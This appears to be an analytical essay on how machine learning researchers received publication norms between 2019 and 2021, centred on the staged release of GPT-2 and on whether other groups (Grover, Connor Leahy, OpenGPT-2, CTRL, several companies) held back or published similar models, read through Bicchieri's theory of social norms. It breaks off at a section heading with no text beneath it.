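# How Machine Learning Researchers Received Publication Norms, and What It Shows About the Field's Cohesion

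## How machine learning research is published and what was proposed

Publication norms are shared expectations about what researchers should publish, withhold, delay or disclose. In machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, researchers have long been expected to share papers, code and trained models promptly and for free. Between 2019 and 2021, three initiatives encouraged them to modify this practice. The company OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 and released it in stages. NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, told authors to discuss the social consequences of their work. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies in 2016, drew up guidance on responsible publication. Researchers' responses were mixed, and one interpretation is that the field is not cohesive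 enough to hold its members to a norm. How far that is right depends partly on how the field publishes.

### Conferences, preprints and careers

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, while researchers in most other sciences publish mainly in journals. Three of these conferences cover the whole field: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Others cover a single area, such as CVPR for computer vision. The fullest account of how the system works is Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation that draws on 42 interviews, most of them with AI researchers, between 2019 and 2021. Shevlane warns that the people who agreed to talk were probably more interested in AI risk or in publication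 than their colleagues were. The interviews are therefore a less reliable guide to researchers' opinions than to how publishing works.

Researchers submit a short paper, typically eight or nine pages, to a conference by a fixed deadline. Other researchers review it on scientific merit, without seeing the authors' names. The conference publishes the accepted papers on its website and invites the authors to present them, usually as posters. The first author is often a junior researcher who did most of the work, and the last is often a senior researcher who supervised it. Neither needs a university post. Once a paper is published, the authors can expect a citation, but the conference system gives them no way to stop anyone from using the ideas, so any restraint has to come before publication.

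Authors often post a paper on arXiv, a free online repository of preprints (papers that have yet to pass peer review), before the reviewers have finished, and the conferences tolerate this. In its current handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) promises that a preprint carrying the authors' names will not lead to rejection, and asks only that reviewers not look for it. Its stated reason is that authors should be able to put a public date on their work and get it to other scientists quickly. Because of preprints, a conference that rejects a paper cannot keep it from readers, who may already have had it for months.

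Conference acceptance still matters a great deal to researchers' careers. Employers advertising research jobs ask for first-author papers at named conferences, and universities and company laboratories both consider publications when deciding on promotions. Researchers plan their working year around the submission deadlines. Shevlane calls this system the most important institution in AI research and describes it as "a kind of structured anarchy", comparable to a market because it coordinates thousands of people with nobody in charge. It also gives the organisers of a few conferences power over researchers that nobody else in the field has, at least over those who need acceptances.

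Universities and companies publish at the same conferences. Google's researchers had 178 papers at NeurIPS 2020, more than any university group, and Microsoft's had 95, slightly fewer than Stanford or MIT. Even Google accounted for only about one in eleven of the nearly 2,000 accepted papers. But company laboratories train an especially high proportion of the largest models, which need more computing power and engineering effort than a university group can normally provide.

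The field has also grown very fast. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS (2025) accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions, or about a quarter. NeurIPS (2026) needs three cities for this year's meeting, which opens in Sydney on 6 December with satellites in Atlanta and Paris. ICML (2026) opened in Seoul in July with 24,661 submissions and 20,456 people attending in person. The 2019 meeting, held in the year of GPT-2, drew 6,483 people, so at least two-thirds of those in Seoul had not attended it. A norm that researchers had agreed on in 2019 would have had to be passed on to a great many newcomers.

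### The openness norm and where it came from

In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the law professor Crootof (2019) describes the expectation of sharing as a norm of openness "consciously created by early giants in the field". Crootof says its purpose is to let other researchers check an advance and the whole field build on it.

In October 2001, forty members of the editorial board of the *Machine Learning Journal* resigned in a joint letter, which Jordan circulated to colleagues in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (2001). The publisher charged institutions $1,050 a year for full access and individuals $120, and none of the money went to authors. The editors wrote that this arrangement had made sense when papers were hard to circulate, but that the internet had removed the need for it. They supported the *Journal of Machine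 Learning Research*, founded the year before, which anyone could read for free and which let authors keep their copyright. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Researchers defended the same principle in 2018, when the publisher Springer Nature announced a subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*. *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?* (Price, 2018) excerpts a report in *Science* that about 3,000 people, mostly academic computer scientists, had promised by 15 May not to submit to the journal, review for it or edit it. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, who had signed the letter of 2001, started the boycott. The signatories objected to journals that charge either authors or readers. The boycott is impressive evidence that researchers agreed, but weaker evidence that they will make sacrifices for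 a norm, because the journal had not yet published an issue and nearly all the main conferences in the field were already free to read and to publish in.

Both episodes concerned papers, and the expectation that researchers would share code took hold later. Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues (2007), in *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning*, complained that researchers were not openly sharing their implementations and asked for stronger incentives to do so. By 2019 authors habitually put their code on GitHub, a website for hosting software, and linked to it from the paper, which reviewers viewed favourably. If a model was expensive to train, other researchers expected the authors to upload the trained model too.

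Even so, the openness norm was firm for papers but looser for code, data and models. NeurIPS "strongly encourage[s]" authors of accepted papers to supply code and data when appropriate, but does not require it for acceptance. Google and Facebook have kept certain datasets in-house while their own researchers used them, such as Google's JFT-300M, a collection of labelled images. The 2019 argument centred on models.

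### What a trained model is and how others can rebuild it

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates which word is likely to come next. It uses a neural network, a large web of simple units joined by connections of differing strength. The numbers that set these strengths are called weights, or parameters, and they are arbitrary before training. During training, the program predicts each next word in a vast body of text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar first and then something of what the text is about.

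OpenAI trained GPT-2 in this way on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Its largest version had 1.5 billion weights. The user gives such a model an opening, and the model repeatedly picks a likely next word and adds it to the text. GPT-2 produced a coherent nine-paragraph news article from a two-sentence opening about unicorns in the Andes.

Researchers share a trained model by uploading its weights and the code that defines the network's structure. Anyone who downloads both can run the model, copy it or adapt it to another task without repeating the training. Crootof points out that researchers can always release something later, but they cannot recall what they have released.

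Withholding the weights does not put a model permanently out of reach, because another group may be able to build a rough equal of it. This is replication, and it takes four things:

- **A description of the method.** The paper normally supplies this: the network's design, its size and how the researchers trained it.
- **Training code.** A capable group can write its own from the paper, though it will have to guess at details the paper leaves out.
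- **Data.** If the original text came from the public internet, others can collect something similar.
- **Computing power.** For this there is no workaround. Shevlane puts the cost of rerunning the more demanding projects at many weeks and thousands of dollars or more. For GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, one estimate of the computing bill was around $5 million.

Replication is routine when the method, code and data are all public and computing power is cheap enough to rent. Without the code and data, it is slower and less certain. How long a withheld model stays out of circulation then depends on how many other groups can afford the training run and whether they choose to do it and publish the result, neither of which the original developer controls.

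### The three initiatives

The proposals described here came from within machine learning, and no government imposed them. Shevlane contrasts this with nuclear physics during the Second World War, which the United States placed under strict secrecy, and with the 2011 dispute over two papers on making H5N1 influenza more transmissible, in which a federal advisory board recommended against publication. Backers of the machine learning proposals could rely only on the influence they already had.

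**Staged release of GPT-2.** By 2018, a report on the malicious use of AI and OpenAI's own charter had both raised the idea that some AI research might call for limited publication. OpenAI acted on this idea on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but declined to release the trained model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam or abuse. It published a much smaller version, with 117 million weights, and withheld the weights of the larger models, the training code and key elements of the dataset. According to CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, OpenAI announced in a May update that it planned to release the rest in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman,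 2019) says the purpose was to leave time between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. The policy formally restrained only OpenAI, but the delay could work only if other groups able to build such a model also held back.

For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required every author to include a broader impact statement on the possible social consequences of their work. The requirement covered even those who prove theorems with no foreseeable application, and it came from a body that could reject their papers. NeurIPS also introduced ethics review, in which reviewers examined flagged submissions on ethical grounds. The organisers of the 2021 conference softened the statement requirement, and authors have since completed a paper checklist covering reproducibility, ethics and social impact.

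**Industry guidance.** In 2019, the Partnership on AI hosted an event on the tension between open research and precaution. In 2021 it published a white paper with recommendations for individual researchers, heads of research organisations, and conferences and journals. The Partnership addressed the widest audience of the three but had the least leverage, because it could only advise and had no power to reject papers or withhold models.

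### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April–May 2018 | About 3,000 people pledge to boycott *Nature Machine Intelligence* over its subscription model |
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases only the smallest version (117 million weights) |
| May 2019 | OpenAI releases the 345-million version and announces a staged release |
| August 2019 | OpenAI releases the 762-million version |
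| November 2019 | OpenAI releases the full 1.5-billion version with code and weights, and calls the process a "test case" |
| May 2020 | The GPT-3 paper appears; OpenAI keeps the weights and offers access through its own servers |
| 2020 | NeurIPS requires broader impact statements and begins ethics review |
| 2021 | NeurIPS introduces the paper checklist; the Partnership on AI publishes its white paper |
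| 2026 | NeurIPS keeps the checklist compulsory and does not require a separate section on broader impacts |
| 6 December 2026 | NeurIPS opens its 2026 conference in Sydney |

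## What a binding research norm is and how reactions can test for one

People use the word "norm" for what most members of a group do, for what its rules require and for what its members think right. These often differ. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Bicchieri describes a culture where many people condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. An observer who knew that someone there disapproved of bribes still could not tell whether that person would pay one. For researchers, an opinion survey, a conference rulebook and a count of impact statements each provide evidence of a different sense of "norm", and none of them is enough to show that a norm exists.

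### What makes a rule a norm

Bicchieri's definition turns on what people expect of one another. In the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, a rule counts as a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population meets two conditions:

- They know that the rule exists and which situations it covers.
- They prefer to follow it in those situations if they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to.

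In *Game-theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso call a belief about what others will do first-order, and a belief about what others think one ought to do second-order. These two beliefs are enough for some people to follow a rule, because they see the others' expectation as legitimate. Other people will follow it only if they also think that breaking it may bring a penalty.

Everyone who meets both conditions is a conditional follower. The actual followers are those who also believe that the "if" is satisfied, and there may be far fewer of them. A norm can therefore exist among people who rarely act on it, because each doubts that the others will.

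Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, to show what a norm changes. Suppose two laboratories have each built a model, and both would prefer neither model to circulate for a few months. The payoffs in this example are from *The Rules We Live By*. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the laboratory choosing the row.

| | Other laboratory holds back | Other laboratory publishes |
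|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Publish** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A laboratory that cares only about its own payoff will publish whatever the other does, because publishing earns it 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other publishes. If both reason this way, they get 1 each, though both holding back would have earned them 3 each. A laboratory that follows a norm of restraint ranks the outcomes differently: both holding back is best, followed by both publishing, publishing alone, and holding back alone. It therefore does best to hold back if the other will, and to publish if the other won't. The norm turns a conflict of interest into a coordination problem, but only as long as each laboratory expects the other to conform.

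This makes reactions harder to interpret. A laboratory that publishes a model like the one its rival has withheld may reject the norm, or it may accept the norm but doubt that anyone else will follow it. To tell which, an observer has to find out what the laboratory's researchers expected others to do.

The dependence on others also separates a norm from a habit. People brush their teeth whether or not they think their neighbours do. A written rule exists as soon as somebody with authority publishes it, and it carries formal penalties, whereas people who break a norm face gossip, open censure or ostracism, if anything. A written rule can become a norm only once people expect each other to keep it.

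Shared opinion is easy to mistake for a norm because people misjudge one another. *The Rules We Live By* includes a study from Oregon in the early 1970s. Every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. Asking only about the landlords' own views would not have revealed this misjudgment.

Norms of restraint are especially hard to observe because following them means not acting. Bicchieri points out that when people don't do something, we can't tell from that alone whether a prohibition is the reason. A company that keeps a model's weights private, for example, may be following a norm or protecting a product.

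### Five features of a binding norm

Not every norm in Bicchieri's sense is binding. Some go unenforced, and some cost next to nothing to follow. A binding norm is one that members follow even when it costs them something, because they expect a breach to bring a penalty or a loss of standing. It has five features:

| Feature | What would show it | What can pass for it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed content | Researchers name the same acts as required or forbidden | Agreement on a phrase such as "responsible publication" |
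| Mutual expectation | Researchers predict that others will comply and will object to a breach | A high approval figure in a survey |
| Compliance when it is costly | People give up credit, speed or money in order to comply | Compliance by people who lose nothing |
| Penalties for breach | Colleagues, reviewers or employers treat offenders worse | Penalties in a handbook that nobody applies |
| Reach | The norm covers everyone able to break it | Compliance by those who volunteered |

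In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) held that science belongs to the community of scientists, who owe each other full communication rather than secrecy. But scientists win recognition only for what they publish, so a scientist who shares a finding usually gains by it. Ordinary sharing is therefore weak evidence that the openness norm binds anyone. Researchers who follow a norm of restraint in publishing give up credit, so such a norm is harder to establish, but each case of compliance is better evidence that it is binding.

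Reactions were a large part of Merton's evidence for the norms of science. Nobody had codified these norms, so he inferred them from scientists' customs, their writings about the scientific spirit and their indignation when someone violated them. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, kept important discoveries unpublished, and the novelist Aldous Huxley commented that "such a man is selfish and anti-social". People do not normally use those words about shyness, and Merton took them as a sign that Cavendish had violated a real obligation.

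A breach can be evidence that a norm exists when people object to it. After ninety-three German scientists and scholars issued a manifesto in 1914, German, French and English scientists accused their enemies' scientists of nationalist bias. Merton observed that this charge is damaging only among people who think science should ignore nationality. Breaches that nobody minds are evidence against a norm. The reason for the objection also matters, since anger at a laboratory for withholding a model is evidence for the openness norm and against a norm of restraint.

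How widely researchers must follow a norm depends on its purpose. If one author in twenty skips an impact statement, the other nineteen statements are as useful as before. But withholding a model fails if one group publishes a replication, so it can fail even when nearly every group holds back. If each group able to replicate the model has an independent 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is about 60% with ten groups and about 36% with twenty.

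### What cohesion is

Cohesion is a research field's ability to settle on a norm, get those who could break it to follow it, and respond to breaches. Political scientists have studied something similar in groups of experts who advise governments. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share principles about what is worth doing, beliefs about causes, standards for judging knowledge, and a practical project.

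Haas distinguished epistemic communities from disciplines and professions, whose members may agree about methods and facts without agreeing about values. Economists are a profession, for example, while the Keynesians among them may be an epistemic community. By this standard, machine learning is a discipline, so there is no reason to expect its members to share principles about publication. The capacity defined above requires only that researchers be able to arrive at a rule and keep it, even if their reasons differ.

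*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) treats cohesion as a matter of degree and suggests judging it by how a group selects and trains its members, how often and how well they meet, whether they share professional norms, and whether they share a culture. A group need not be strong on all four.

Cohesion does not require unanimity. Haas expected intense internal debate even in an epistemic community. Cross reports that when governments tell their senior European Union military officers to oppose an existing consensus, the officers will often stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read out the instructions. This lets them avoid breaking with their colleagues even though their governments still disagree.

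Friendliness helps make a field cohesive, but it is not the same as cohesion. Cross thinks that informal meetings build strong ties, but people can get on well at conferences for years and never hold each other to anything. A cohesive field can also be large. Medicine is a large and scattered profession, yet it has kept up an expensive norm. Merton quotes R. H. Shryock's observation that the profession has usually frowned on doctors who take out patents, and has done so since patent law began in the seventeenth century.

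Explaining anything by cohesion risks circularity. If the only evidence that a field lacks cohesion is that it did not adopt some norm, then saying it did not adopt the norm because it lacks cohesion just redescribes the failure. The explanation needs separate evidence, such as Cross's measures or the way researchers treat breaches of other norms. Even researchers who could adopt a rule may decline because they think it is a bad one.

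### Two invented fields

Suppose 480 of the 500 toxicologists in a field say that anyone who discovers a cheap new poison should wait six months before publishing, so that hospitals can prepare. Yet every toxicologist who discovers one publishes at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, beliefs about what people ought to do match behaviour only when people prefer to conform if others do and believe that others will. The toxicologists may lack that preference or that belief.

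If the toxicologists would wait to publish once they were sure their rivals would too, they have a norm that none of them follows, and a joint pledge with a common start date might get them to follow it. If they would publish regardless, they only share an opinion. Nothing binds them in either case, though a survey would have suggested that a norm did.

A norm can be binding even when hardly anyone accepts it. In a hypothetical example, archaeologists must deposit their field notes in a public archive within a month of a dig. They complain about this constantly but still comply, because editors return papers without a deposit and colleagues stop inviting offenders to dig. Bicchieri describes a different case, in which a norm survives widespread private dislike because each person mistakes the others' compliance for conviction. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The archaeologists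 complain openly, so they know their colleagues dislike the rule too, and they comply to avoid the penalties.

The archaeologists could still follow the rule's wording but defeat its purpose by depositing illegible notes. An observer therefore has to check whether people fulfill a norm's purpose as well as whether they follow its text.

Reception therefore includes both what researchers said about an initiative and what they did when it applied to them. Neither the toxicologists' approval nor the archaeologists' complaints were evidence of whether a norm was binding.

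### Whether anyone can govern the field

Shevlane instead asks whether anyone can govern AI research in its current form or whether it is too anarchic. The main tool is the knowledge-control regime, a concept Shevlane takes from Stephen Hilgartner's 2017 book on the Human Genome Project. A knowledge-control regime is an arrangement that determines who may see, use, change or pass on a piece of knowledge. Examples include patent protection and the rules of confidentiality between therapists and patients. Some regimes rest on law and others on informal practice. Under the genome project's Bermuda Principles, for example, researchers had to upload a DNA sequence within 24 hours of generating it.

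Hilgartner describes these regimes in terms borrowed from the legal philosopher Wesley Hohfeld. A right places a duty on somebody else, while a privilege is a freedom to act that nobody else has a right to prevent. A machine learning laboratory has the privilege of deciding when and how to share a model it has trained. Other researchers may think less of the laboratory for waiting, but they cannot demand that it release the weights or that it wait. A binding norm of restraint would replace this privilege with a duty.

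Anyone setting up a new regime also needs what Shevlane calls a basis for control. OpenAI had one because, for a time, nobody else had GPT-2, and NeurIPS had one in peer review. Without such a basis, Shevlane finds the field hard to govern for structural reasons. Nearly all the knowledge needed to build a given system is already public. The people who could build it are spread across many universities and companies and have few obligations to each other, and few of them, at least in universities, have superiors who could forbid a line of research. Progress also comes in thousands of short papers, so it is hard to attribute a dangerous capability to any one of them.

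Shevlane compares AI researchers with the hill peoples of Southeast Asia who, in James Scott's account, avoided rice and grew crops such as sweet potatoes, which tax collectors found harder to assess and carry off. Researchers who give their work away can disclaim responsibility for the consequences, even though conference papers seem as easy to track as rice because they have named authors and go through review on a fixed schedule.

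Anarchy of this kind is one possible cause of low cohesion. Even if every member of a field wanted the norm, they would have few means of holding each other to it. Shevlane found that interviewees who opposed new controls argued that control was futile, often because other groups could easily replicate the work, and seldom that AI was harmless. In Bicchieri's terms, some of them may have been conditional followers, willing to follow a norm if others did but not expecting them to.

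### The inference and what would test it

An early version of the argument about cohesion appears in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020). The Institute wrote that few people had tried to create such norms because the field was fragmented in how it researches, develops and funds the technology, and that many of the existing norms contradicted each other. The three initiatives of 2019 to 2021 allow a fuller version:

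1. A cohesive field, offered a reasonable publication norm, would adopt it or a substitute.
2. Staged release, the impact statement and the industry guidance were fair tests of this.
3. Researchers' reception was divided, and their compliance was partial or merely formal.
4. So the field lacks the cohesion that binding norms need.

Divided reactions to a proposed norm and patchy compliance with it are not enough to show that a field lacks cohesion, because a cohesive field may adopt a substitute. The record must also show that no substitute took hold.

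**Premise 1** is about research fields in general, so most of the evidence for it has to come from outside machine learning. It gains support if fields that are strong on Cross's measures have usually adopted reasonable norms when someone proposed them, and loses support if such fields have refused those norms or taken decades to accept them. The premise also needs to specify how long a field has to adopt a norm, because otherwise no delay could count against the field. Shevlane suggests that machine learning's norms may settle with time, in which case 2019 to 2021 was only an early stage.

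Whether Premise 2 holds depends on the proposals and on who made them. A fair test needs a rule that researchers could understand and follow, a risk they had reason to take seriously, and a proposer whose standing they accepted. If critics granted all of this and objected only to the burden of complying, the test was fair. If they instead objected to a vague instruction or a self-interested proposer, and backed an alternative, they were judging the proposal, as members of a cohesive field might also have done. Objections in the name of openness are a particular problem for the premise, because researchers who unite to defend an existing norm are showing some cohesion.

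Much depends on these two premises. Suppose someone starts at even odds on whether the field is cohesive, and thinks that a field without cohesion would reject a given proposal 90% of the time. If a cohesive field would have rejected it only 10% of the time, a rejection raises the probability that the field lacks cohesion to 90%. If the proposal was poor enough for a cohesive field to reject it half the time, the probability rises only to about 64%. If a cohesive field would also have rejected it 90% of the time, the rejection is no evidence either way. Three rejections are stronger evidence than one, but they don't count as three separate pieces of evidence if researchers turned down all three proposals for the same reason.

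**Premise 3** can be checked against the record. It is stronger if groups that could have complied did not, if authors filled required statements with stock phrases, and if nobody commented on breaches. Researchers complying when it was burdensome would count against it, even if they complained throughout, and so would real penalties or a gradual convergence on one practice. The result also depends on whose reactions are counted, because a few dozen people arguing on social media can make a field look split when most of its members have no settled view.

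The conclusion could be too broad even if all three premises hold. If machine learning researchers reliably penalise plagiarism or invented results, they can sustain some binding norms, and it follows at most that they lack the cohesion for norms of restraint.

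## How other research groups acted while GPT-2 was withheld

At least eight other groups trained models like GPT-2 in 2019 and had to decide whether to publish them. A single release by another group would end OpenAI's delay, so staged release posed the same problem as Bicchieri's prisoner's dilemma, but with more laboratories.

OpenAI knew that it depended on other researchers, and acknowledged in its February announcement that some of them could reproduce GPT-2 and publish it. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. It also had to act before anyone else, because nobody can delay a capability that is already public. In January 2019, Google researchers had described a related model and listed writing long, realistic articles among its possible uses. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that this had influenced the decision to withhold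 GPT-2, because OpenAI expected Google to handle such a model in the usual way.

### OpenAI's schedule

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over 264 days. It released the version with 124 million weights on 14 February 2019, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version on 20 August and the 1.5-billion version on 5 November. OpenAI first reported the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later revised them.

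OpenAI's release schedule depended on other groups' progress as well as on the risk of misuse. OpenAI said it released the 355-million-parameter version partly because many groups could already train a model of similar ability. This made the schedule easier for others to respect, since at each stage OpenAI was trying to hold back only models that fewer groups could build. It also made the schedule a weaker test of their restraint at the smaller sizes than at the largest.

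### Grover

In late May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published a paper on Grover, a set of language models trained on news articles. The project had taken about two months. A user gives Grover a headline and a web address, and it writes a matching article. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team built Grover as a defense, because a model that generates fake news can be adapted to detect it.

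The team kept back its largest generator, which was about the size of the full GPT-2, but published the smaller ones, all the detectors and the training code. Researchers could request the largest generator by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that more than 30 research teams had received it. Zellers told Shevlane that the vetting consisted of searching for the applicant's name on Google, and that a university address might help.

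Zellers disagreed with OpenAI about the danger and thought that keeping models from researchers was the greater risk. Even so, he told Shevlane that he had not published the largest generator immediately because doing so might "rub people the wrong way". Other language researchers had told him that they considered such models dangerous. His delay is some of the better evidence that a norm of restraint had begun to form, because he acted on his belief about what others thought (a second-order belief, in Bicchieri's sense) even though he did not share their concern.

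The team's restraint was only partial, however. Its public website let anyone generate articles with the full-size model. In *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector* (2019), the blogger Jonathan Fly compared this to a back door to the full GPT-2. The team also released models in the same sizes as OpenAI, but Grover was better than GPT-2 at writing fake news, so a Grover model may have been riskier to publish than a GPT-2 model of the same size.

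In September the team published the largest generator too, explaining that other large models were by then public. A group that complied only as long as others did would have done the same, but so would one that had wanted to publish all along and now had an excuse. Zellers had already said that the team made its rules "in a completely unilateral way" and warned that the next group might choose different ones. He wanted the field to agree on norms and suggested that reviewers might vote on whether to release a model.

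### Connor Leahy

On 6 June, 112 days after OpenAI's announcement, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, wrote that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would publish his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the project had taken 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. He had never worked with GPT-2's type of network or with the chips he trained his model on. He had already published a model slightly larger than the biggest one OpenAI had released by then.

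Leahy told Shevlane that he had thought OpenAI was a large organisation hoarding information, and that withholding the model had made it more enticing. He emailed OpenAI when he posted his plan, and the next day he spoke with its head of policy Jack Clark and two GPT-2 researchers. They told him more about how people might misuse the model. This weakened some of his arguments, but he still intended to publish.

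Leahy then talked to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris did not think that releasing this model would do much harm, but he argued that researchers would one day build something dangerous, and that by then it needed to be normal for laboratories to take their time before publishing. Leahy found this persuasive at once. On 13 June he announced that he would keep the model private, and he later told Shevlane that he had not wanted to become famous as the first person to break the norm.

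Leahy is the clearest example of someone holding back for the sake of the norm itself, since he was never fully convinced that GPT-2 was dangerous. But he gave up less than he had first thought, because his model was much weaker than OpenAI's, as he reported in *Addendum*, published with the decision.

| Test text | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
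| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted his GPT-2 replica was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He still held it back because he thought its faults were easy to fix and that someone could use it as a shortcut to a stronger model.

People on the forum LessWrong debated the decision under a post with the same title as Leahy's second essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. One commenter called the gesture purely symbolic and suggested that an essay on restraint was a dignified way out after an embarrassing failure. The post's author replied that an hour with friendly people from a prestigious company had not changed Leahy's mind, which would be odd if he was mainly after status. Both motives may have played a part. Later in the discussion, Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy without the public announcement of the plan, which matters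 more for the question of coordination. The system worked because Leahy, a student who intended to break the schedule, gave 25 days' notice and asked people to argue with him.

According to the Wikipedia article *Connor Leahy*, Leahy co-founded the research group EleutherAI in July 2020, at first to replicate GPT-3, so he had not come to oppose replication in general.

### OpenGPT-2 and CTRL

Two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, gave no such notice. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version, they and their colleagues published *OpenGPT-2*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone could download. Shevlane notes that it generally scored slightly worse on tests than the largest GPT-2 but better than the 774-million version. It was the first public model roughly equal to the one OpenAI was withholding.

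Gokaslan and Cohen described themselves as master's students with no experience of language modelling. To replace OpenAI's unpublished dataset, they used OpenAI's method of collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They adapted Grover's training code and kept most of its settings. The Grover team had withheld its largest generator but published its training code, one of the components OpenAI was withholding.

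Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and that they had shown it was not. They also thought large models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. They had tried several times and failed to reach the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions, but they did not tell OpenAI's policy team that they planned to publish. No one can know whether a conversation like Leahy's would have changed their minds.

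In September, researchers at the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion weights that was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer. A user could, for example, ask for text in the style of a Reddit forum on conspiracy theories. Some critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to misuse effectively, so CTRL removed one reason to think such models were harmless.

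Salesforce's researchers wrote at length about the ethics of releasing CTRL and consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, but not OpenAI's policy team. They argued that publication made the work reproducible and helped researchers prepare defences, and that voluntary moratoriums by scientists could not adequately govern misuse. They asked users not to promote violence or other harms with the model, but admitted that the request had no legal force.

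OpenAI did not treat the publication of CTRL as a breach. Solaiman's report for OpenAI lists the decision to publish it as a trial of processes built on OpenAI's joint work with the Partnership. It also praises the Grover team and the company Hugging Face for caution in withholding models. If publishing a model and withholding it can both count as "responsible publication", researchers have accepted the phrase without settling what it requires.

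There is also no sign that the field penalised the groups that published. Solaiman's report thanks Gokaslan and Cohen for their feedback, alongside Leahy and Zellers. Brown University later celebrated the dataset the two had built as students there, in *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), which put its downloads at close to 500,000 a month. Leahy told Shevlane that researchers were instead penalised for withholding work, and that the default was still "publish everything or we will make fun of you".

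### Companies that held models back

Several companies followed OpenAI's example, for different reasons. Hugging Face, which then made a conversational AI system and was publicly committed to open-source work, trained its own version of GPT-2 soon after the announcement. In May it wrote that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that publishing first would have been unfair, and that it expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. This was courtesy between developers, and it would have applied even if GPT-2 had posed no risk.

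The Israeli company AI21 thought OpenAI overestimated the danger of fake news. It still published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator in August, out of respect for "colleagues who have thought hard about these issues". AI21 followed a norm it disagreed with, and it had something to lose, because it was advertising a new system that it could show only at reduced size.

In the same month, NVIDIA, the leading maker of the graphics chips most researchers use to train models, announced an 8.3-billion-parameter model called Megatron. It published the training code but not the weights. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings. The code mattered more to NVIDIA's business than the weights because it helped customers train large models on NVIDIA's chips. Gokaslan thought a high-school student with this code and enough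 money could build something like GPT-2. NVIDIA therefore formally complied with staged release by withholding the weights, but made replication easier by publishing the code.

Researchers at Facebook and Harvard trained a 1.4-billion model for a paper in June on detecting machine-written text, and did not publish the model. Three other decisions came as OpenAI's schedule was ending or after it had ended:

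- In November 2019, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot model but left out a small amount of code needed to produce replies. One of the authors linked to substitutes that other people had written.
- In January 2020, Google withheld the weights of a 2.6-billion chatbot, explaining that it was still weighing the risks and benefits.
- In February 2020, Microsoft announced a 17-billion language model and did not share its weights. The OpenAI employee attributed this to concern about the risks of generated text.

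The full GPT-2 was already public by the time of the 2020 decisions, so they cannot have been meant to protect OpenAI's schedule. They may reflect a more general caution that had spread to the largest laboratories, but the motive could also have been commercial. Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers involved.

Shevlane argues that companies found it easier than universities to hold back work because their managers can stop a paper. Industrial laboratories review papers internally before publication, and they employ policy staff, lawyers and press officers to consider the consequences. The record mostly fits this explanation, though Salesforce, also a company, published anyway.

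Employees' opinions did not always match their organisation's conduct. NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI had each withheld a large model. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the NVIDIA engineer Chip Huyen doubted that staged release had been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but thought it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but questioned the fanfare.

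### Google's free computing

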